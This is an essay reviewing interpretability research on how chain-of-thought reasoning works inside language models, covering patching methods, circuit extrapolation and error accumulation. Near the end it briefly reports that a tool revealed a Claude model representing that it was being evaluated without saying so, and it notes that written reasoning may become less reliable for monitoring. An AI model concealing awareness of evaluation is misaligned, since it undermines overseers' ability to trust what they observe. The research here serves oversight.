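Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared the features that are active in two small Pythia models with and without a chain of thought. They gave the models school word problems, either alone or after three worked examples, and copied features from the run with examples into the run without. This made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but had no reliable benefit in the 70-million-parameter model and sometimes did harm.

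The study is weaker evidence about written reasoning than its title suggests, because Chen and colleagues took activations from the second layer at the last token of the input, before the model had written any reasoning. The difference between the two runs may therefore reflect the worked examples. Ranking features by how much they differed between the runs also appears to be a poor way to find the ones that matter, since randomly chosen features often helped more than the top-ranked ones. In one comparison, the log-probability of the answer rose by 4.3 with random features and by 1.2 with the top-ranked ones.

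### Why circuit discovery stops at one token

Most automated methods for finding circuits depend on gradients. Testing each component separately by activation patching is slow, so researchers often estimate all the effects together, using

effect of a component ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the component's activation and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The derivative ∂m/∂a gives the change in the output for a small change in the activation. One backward calculation through the network supplies this derivative for every component.

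The method works within a forward pass because every operation there is smooth or nearly so. It fails across a sampling step because the sampled token has no useful derivative. A small change to an activation might raise the probability of writing 2820 from 90% to 91%, but the token itself usually stays the same and occasionally switches to a different one.

Researchers can hold the text fixed and calculate gradients through the attention to earlier positions. But this leaves out any influence that comes from changing which words the model writes. If a neuron matters because it makes the model write 2820 rather than 2720, holding 2820 fixed removes that effect from the calculation.

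Resampling the rest of the chain after each intervention would capture that influence but would take a lot of compute. For a model with 1,000 attention heads, generating 100 continuations of 2,000 tokens per head would require 200 million tokens for a single problem. Comparing two chains is also difficult, because the same step may appear at different positions or in only one of them.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the problem by building a separate circuit for each sentence. It drops tokens the model was almost certain to write and traces only the most informative of the rest. The circuits can describe what happens within a step, but the steps are still connected through sampled text.

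### Patching along the sequence

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, August 2026) extended activation patching to a whole chain of thought. The study used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model without reasoning training, on 32 simple word problems. The model answered each problem once with written steps and once directly, and both prompts led it to introduce the result with "The answer is".

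For every token in the written steps, they took the output of each attention head and copied it into the direct run, at the position just after "The answer is". They then measured how far the direct run had moved towards the run with reasoning. One of their measures was

recovery = (M_patched − M_direct) / (M_reasoning − M_direct)

where M is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor.

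Patching any single head made no meaningful difference, so Dura and colleagues grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of them together. This moved the direct run substantially towards the run with reasoning. Activations from a different problem's chain had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. The heads therefore seem to carry some information specific to the problem and some common to the task.

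They also switched off the chosen heads and tested the model in three ways. The table gives the model's accuracy when the heads were chosen by how closely patching them reproduced the probabilities from the run with reasoning.

| Heads switched off | Bare equations | Direct answers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Chosen with activations from the same problem | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0% |
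| Chosen with activations from another problem | 6.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Chosen with random activations | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Chosen at random | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

The fall to zero is less specific to these heads, and to written reasoning, than it looks. With heads chosen using random activations, accuracy with written reasoning still fell to 12.5%, or four of the 32 problems. The heads behind the fall to zero also mattered for bare equations, which involve no written reasoning. Dura and colleagues accept that these heads support several functions, including keeping the answer phrase in place and separating the problem from the worked example.

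A more basic limitation is that the patches come from the whole sequence but all go to one position in a run without written steps. The method can show which parts of a chain hold information that helps with the answer, but it cannot follow an effect from one written step to the next. The method is also slow. Even with a model this small, each token took about 30 seconds on one graphics card, so a 10,000-token trace would take more than three days.

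### Attribution by policy gradients

Reinforcement learning avoids differentiating through sampling by using the policy-gradient identity, which needs only the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. Developers apply the identity to the weights, but it works for anything that affects those probabilities, including the activation of a head or neuron.

One proposal combines this identity with an existing method of circuit discovery. Each component j gets a dial z_j, which is 1 when the component works normally and 0 when it has the activation from a corrupted input. The model writes many chains at several settings between 0 and 1, and a score D measures how far each outcome differs from the normal model's behaviour. For each setting, the component's influence is

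E[D · Σ_t ∂ log H_z(x_t | x_<t) / ∂z_j]

where H_z is the model with its dials at z, and x_t is the token at position t. Averaging over the settings gives the component's attribution. If turning up a head makes the model more likely to write 2820, and chains containing 2820 end well, the head gets credit even though the benefit appears many tokens later.

The proposal's author had not implemented it, partly because common software does not easily support mixing normal and corrupted activations while generating text. A commenter doubted that the method would work on long chains, where a tiny early change can send the reasoning in a different direction. The author replied that no method could estimate effects in a truly chaotic system, but that the effects might be stable even if the gradient estimates were noisy. In that case, running many chains with and without a component might give better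 estimates.

Li and colleagues did implement a similar method, called Integrated Policy Gradient. It gradually raises activations from zero to their normal values instead of starting from a corrupted input, and weights each token's gradient by how good the outcome was. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, switching off the top-ranked features reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random features reduced it only to 59.8%. Performance on a test of general instructions barely changed, so the top-ranked features matter particularly for mathematics.

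Amplifying the chosen features produced smaller gains. Accuracy rose from 63% to 66% on MATH-500 and from 25% to 35% on GPQA-Diamond. It rose from 10% to 20% on the AIME, but the model solved only three more problems, and it also solved two more than before when random neurons were amplified instead.

Li and colleagues also compared the method's top neurons with those found by a more direct test that switched off groups of neurons. Only about 30% matched, but this was well above the 9% for the best of three older attribution methods and the 6% for random choices.

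The same neurons seemed to matter in a distilled R1 model from the same family. Amplifying them, without repeating the analysis, raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 60.6% to 63.8%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation preserves and strengthens existing mechanisms. But Venhoff and colleagues measured 93.4% on the same benchmark for a distilled model of that size, which suggests that Li and colleagues' test conditions lowered the starting score. Amplification may have partly corrected for those conditions.

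The doubt about long chains also remains, because the Qwen model's solutions to school word problems averaged about 320 tokens, while reasoning models can write many thousands. The method ranks individual neurons and features but does not identify the connections between them, so it does not yet recover a circuit that runs through the text.

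## What can circuits found in small models' single passes still tell us?

Nobody has mapped a circuit through a whole reasoning trace, so most detailed knowledge of mechanisms still comes from small models that answer in a single pass. Using that knowledge to explain a large reasoning model requires three inferences.

| Inference | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From a small model's pass to a large model's pass | The large model uses the same algorithm, even if different heads carry it out | Extra layers and heads allow a different method |
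| From a pass that answers alone to a pass inside a chain | The surrounding text doesn't change what the mechanism does or how accurate it is | The text already contains the answer, or earlier errors make new ones more likely |
| From single passes to the whole trace | The outcome follows from how well the model does each step | Planning, checking and correction decide the outcome |

Many of the reasoning models that researchers study also come from distillation, which seems to change a model's mechanisms more than RL does.

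### A circuit that picks out a name

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model predicts "Mary". The circuit contains 26 attention heads, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). In outline, it works like this:

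1. Heads in the early layers detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Heads in the middle layers carry this information to the last word, "to", and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Heads in the late layers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

A model could also reach "Mary" by representing the scene, in which John has the drink and someone else must receive it. The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was thirsty. John gave a drink to" distinguishes this method from a rule that excludes the repeated name. Both names now occur twice, so the rule gives no answer, while a model that represents the scene still gives "Mary".

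Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as the thesis that different physical systems could implement the same mental process, and distinguishes it from multiple realization, the stronger claim that they do. Neural networks provide real examples. The two-layer transformer described earlier multiplied by storing products of digit pairs, whereas larger language models seem to add up many partial rules. Matching answers alone are therefore very weak evidence that a large model uses the same circuit as a small one.

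### Where to compare two models

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they use rats to find out whether a substance causes cancer in people. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel, who points out that extrapolation would be easy if the two populations were the same, but they almost certainly differ in ways that matter. Checking for those differences can lead to what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To confirm that the same mechanism operates in people, researchers may have to learn so much about people that they no longer need the rats.

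Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains it with the example of aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in several animal species. Researchers first trace the metabolic stages from exposure to cancer in animals. They then compare animals and humans only at stages where the two are likely to differ, preferably at a late bottleneck that every effect of the toxin must pass through. If exposure still affects the bottleneck in humans, earlier differences did not block the effect, so researchers can ignore them.

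In the name circuit, the obvious bottleneck is the group of late heads that copy a name. Researchers could change the second "John" to "Mary" and check whether the corresponding heads in a larger model switch their attention from "Mary" to "John". They would not need to find every early head that detects repetition.

A late head in a transformer is often not a true bottleneck, because any later component can read the residual stream. Even in GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over when researchers disable the main copying heads. Before treating the copying heads as a bottleneck, researchers would have to hold the whole group fixed and confirm that upstream changes no longer affect the answer.

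The bottleneck test also shows only that the change reaches the answer. A model that represents the scene would switch its attention in the same way. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers have to compare the middle stage, where GPT-2 Small passes on a signal about which name is repeated. They could copy that signal from one prompt to another in the larger model and check whether it redirects the late heads even when the scene stays the same.

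*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best available analysis of extrapolation, but Howick, Aronson and Glasziou warn that knowledge of a mechanism may not apply outside the controlled conditions in which researchers obtained it, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Circuit findings have the same problem, because they may not apply beyond the prompts researchers chose. According to the 2024 review, methods for finding circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples, so two models could share an algorithm on one sentence template and differ on others.

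### How well circuits carry over to larger models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), researchers used the name circuit to predict accurately how the larger GPT-2 Medium does a different and harder task. By comparing the two circuits, they also found where to intervene to correct the larger model's errors. This is close to what Steel recommends, because the researchers used the small model's circuit to decide which part of the large one to examine.

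*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Components of the name circuit changed, sometimes late in training, but the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components to carry it out. These results are good evidence that the algorithm persists across training and scale, but poor evidence that any particular head keeps its role. The range of sizes is also limited, since DeepSeek-R1 has about 240 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

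One paper reports a comparison at a much larger scale. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits as

τ = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

Between Llama models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, τ was 0.82 for modular arithmetic, 0.74 for factual questions and 0.67 for working out what a pronoun refers to. Between GPT-2 and Llama, the corresponding values were 0.68, 0.49 and 0.38.

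The ranking is plausible, since arithmetic leaves less room for different methods than language does. The high values are harder to accept, because an overlap of 0.82 requires the smaller circuit to have at least 82% as many connections as the larger one, yet circuits in the Pythia models grew with model size. The paper also matches connections by how strongly their activations correlate, but two connections can be active together while serving different functions.

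Some simple mechanisms recur so widely that researchers can reasonably expect to find them in large reasoning models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of induction circuits, which continue repeated sequences. A chain of thought depends heavily on retrieving earlier text, so such circuits are among the most likely to matter there.

Biologists study a few species, such as fruit flies, in great depth so that they have to extrapolate less. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that interpretability researchers should agree on similar "model organisms". A good one would be open and take little compute to run, with public training data and several versions trained from different random starting points. But the paper also warns that work on small toy models can lead researchers to develop methods that fail on realistic ones. The Pythia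 models meet most of the criteria, but nobody trained them to reason at length.

Khosrowi's main objection to comparative process tracing is about prediction. Steel's toxicologists wanted to explain cancers that had already occurred in people. Policymakers often want to predict the effect of an untried policy, such as handing out free bed nets in a new region, without data on whether people there will use them as intended. Researchers with access to a model's weights are better placed, because they can intervene at any stage and observe the result. They lose that advantage with closed models and models that do not exist yet. Yet *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding paper of the field on the hope of anticipating safety problems in models "that have not yet been built". A circuit from today's models can suggest what to look for in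 such a model, but researchers cannot compare the two at any stage.

### From a bare prompt to a line of reasoning

The name circuit may remain intact in a reasoning model but contribute little to the answer. Before completing the sentence, the model might write, "John has the drink, so Mary must be the one who gets it." "John" then occurs three times and "Mary" twice, so both names are repeated. The correct answer is also already in the text, and an attention head that copies earlier conclusions could produce "Mary" without using the repeated-name rule.

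Khosrowi distinguishes three ways populations can differ that apply well here. The values of the relevant variables can differ, as when a chain of thought repeats every name. The strength of an effect can differ, as when a head attends less reliably in a long text. The causal structure can also differ, as when the model uses another route. Only the last means that the model has a different circuit, but any of the three can make results from bare prompts misleading.

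Some evidence suggests that passes inside a reasoning chain reuse the mechanisms found in standalone passes. The attention heads that check Countdown solutions have counterparts in the base model, and a reasoning model encodes the inputs to a logical operation in nearly the same way at every step. But neither result comes from comparing the same calculation done alone and inside a chain.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) provides direct evidence that context can change how accurately a model does a step. The tests used a deliberately simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned values between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge or plan.

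Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A circuit analysis of the first turn alone would therefore not have shown how unreliable the models became.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, and they attribute this drop to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained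 to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

Qwen3 models with thinking on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. RL may have trained the models to aim for correct answers rather than continue the text, or the models may have worked on each turn independently because the software removed their reasoning from previous turns.

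The second possibility matters for what the result implies about long traces, because the thinking models saw wrong answers from earlier turns but not wrong steps in the reasoning they were still writing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an error at step 20 of a trace makes another error more likely at step 80. Researchers could test this by inserting errors into an unfinished trace and measuring the accuracy of later steps that don't depend on those errors.

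### Tools that change the mechanism

Experiments that edit a chain of thought can also change how a forward pass works. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) stud, how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers step by step. For 111 + 435, the chain contains the step 511 + 30 = 541. Kang and colleagues changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641, as it should if it was using the written number.

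Across all the steps tested, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. One explanation is that it had already computed the right result and didn't use the written steps. Another is that it normally uses the written numbers but disregards one that appears wrong.

To separate these explanations, Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from normal runs on 20 other problems. They then imposed those patterns on the model while it processed an altered step.

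| Attention during the second addition | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from normal runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control, showing that fixing attention does not by itself make the model follow the altered number. The edit seems to shift the model's attention away from the altered text. Patching at different layers supports this, since changes in layers 5 to 19 had much more effect than changes in earlier layers, which later layers could still respond to.

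Text editing can therefore make a written step look less important than it normally is. The 73.3% is probably closer to the step's normal role, although fixing the model's attention also puts it in an unnatural state. The result also comes from a single easy task, which the model may be able to do without reasoning, and from chains the researchers put into a standard format.

In the earlier experiment with invented words, by contrast, editing the text had more effect than patching activations. The results may differ because a model can easily recognise a wrong digit in a simple sum, whereas one invented word looks no more wrong than another.

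Neuroscientists have run into the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds' singing, but permanently damaging it disrupted singing only for a time. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions, so its effect was a poor measure of what the silenced region did. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers disable attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input.

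A study of mice suggests a better design. Activity in a movement-planning area recovered soon after researchers silenced it in one half of the brain, but not after they silenced it in both, because the two halves had been acting as backups for each other. Interpretability researchers could likewise run one test that changes 2820 to 2720 in the text and another that also blocks the passes' access to the original question. If the error reaches the answer only in the second test, the question is a backup for the written number, which editing the text alone would not reveal.

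### Small errors in long chains

Single-pass mechanisms may matter more in reasoning models than in models that answer at once, because their errors accumulate. In the earlier example of a hundred-step chain with no correction, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raised the success rate from 37% to 90%. Sinha and colleagues turn the calculation round and ask how long a chain can be before its success rate falls below s. If every step has accuracy p, the answer is approximately

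H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. That 0.9-point improvement could easily go unnoticed on a test of single steps.

Small models' circuits seem to be a good guide to a larger model's algorithm but a weaker guide to how reliably the larger model carries it out, and in a long chain the outcome may depend mainly on that reliability. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though smaller ones also scored perfectly on the first. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out, which would fit the finding that circuits gain components as models grow. They tried to imitate such redundancy by taking a vote among several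 outputs. This did not reproduce the benefit of size, but voting on finished outputs is a crude substitute for redundancy inside a pass.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Self-conditioning violates the first assumption, because one mistake makes the next more likely. If any mistake counts as failure, these later mistakes don't change the result. They matter when a model could still recover, because they make recovery harder.

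Self-correction can change the result much more. Suppose the model finds and fixes a share c of its errors. The chance that a step ends up right is then

p + (1 − p)c

If a model gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%. A circuit that checks results can therefore improve the success rate as much as a tenfold reduction in arithmetic errors.

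Checking helps only if it rarely spoils correct work. If the same model also replaces 1% of its correct results with wrong ones, its effective accuracy falls to 98.91%, and it completes only 33% of hundred-step chains, fewer than if it had never checked. To predict how a long chain will turn out, researchers need to know how often the model corrects errors and how often it introduces them. They can't learn either rate from a circuit for addition.

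Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not do two without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 did about 200 and GPT-5 more than 1,000 with it. If each addition were a separate step, these results would imply about one uncorrected error in 900 steps for R1 and one in 4,500 or more for GPT-5. They don't show how often a single pass was wrong, because the models may have corrected many of their mistakes.

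### Sentences, neurons or practical tools

Researchers disagree about which parts of a reasoning model to study. Bogdan and colleagues work mainly with sentences, and others have adopted their approach. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looks for attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by how much attention those heads give it from much later in the trace. In traces from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, many of the high-scoring sentences planned the next steps or reflected on earlier ones. This agrees with the resampling results, though attention alone does not show that a sentence affected the answer.

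Many philosophers hold that if different brains can implement the same mental process, psychologists can find general laws without waiting for neuroscientists. A similar argument supports studying sentences. The finding that planning sentences have a large effect could hold for many models, whatever circuits produce those sentences. But the method has gaps in the areas that matter most for long chains. Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine error correction, and that their analysis does not fully handle cases in which several sentences would each have been enough to produce the outcome. Their measure of attention also depends partly on where a sentence comes in the trace.

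Other researchers think studying networks directly is more promising than it used to be. Many had given up on individual neurons because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression came largely from fixable problems with early models and tools, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions capture what they do.

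Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar pattern by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

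If these results hold up, researchers will need to extrapolate less from small models, because they can look for circuits in large open ones directly. Understanding individual neurons would still not explain how thousands of passes work together. Average measures can also hide damage that matters in a long chain. testingthewaters cites Tigges and colleagues' result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, but even a small loss of accuracy per step could be serious over several hundred steps. How well the methods work on the private architectures of frontier models is also unknown.

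Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning may become less reliable for monitoring models. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

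The natural language autoencoder is one of these more practical tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its output. Such a tool can help detect what a pass represents without finding a circuit. It doesn't show which components use the information, so it can't replace circuit analysis for questions about how the model computes an answer.

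Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below, which seems the most sensible approach. A sentence may be the right unit for explaining why a model switched to a new method, and a group of neurons for explaining why it then wrote 366 instead of 376. The sentence is the better level for explaining the switch if several different circuits produce the same switch. But the sentence alone is not enough if it leads to success only when a particular checking circuit works.

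### How far the inferences hold

The evidence is much stronger for algorithms on narrow tasks than for anything that depends on a long chain.

| Inference from a small model's circuit | Support | Evidence or missing test |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model of the same family uses the same algorithm on the same narrow task | Well supported up to a few billion parameters | The name circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia |
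| Large reasoning models contain common mechanisms such as induction circuits | Well supported | The mechanisms recur across many models |
| The same heads or neurons do the work in a larger model | Weak | Components change during training and increase with size |
| A pass uses the same circuit when it writes a step of a chain | Weak, though plausible | Nobody has disabled the same components for one calculation in both settings |
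| A step is as accurate late in a chain as on its own | Wrong for models answering without reasoning; untested inside a reasoning trace | Insert errors into an unfinished trace and measure later, independent steps |
| Circuits for individual steps predict which plan a model chooses or whether a long trace succeeds | Untested | Requires the circuits for planning and correction, and their error rates |
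| The same algorithms will appear in future architectures | Untested | Requires access to the new models |
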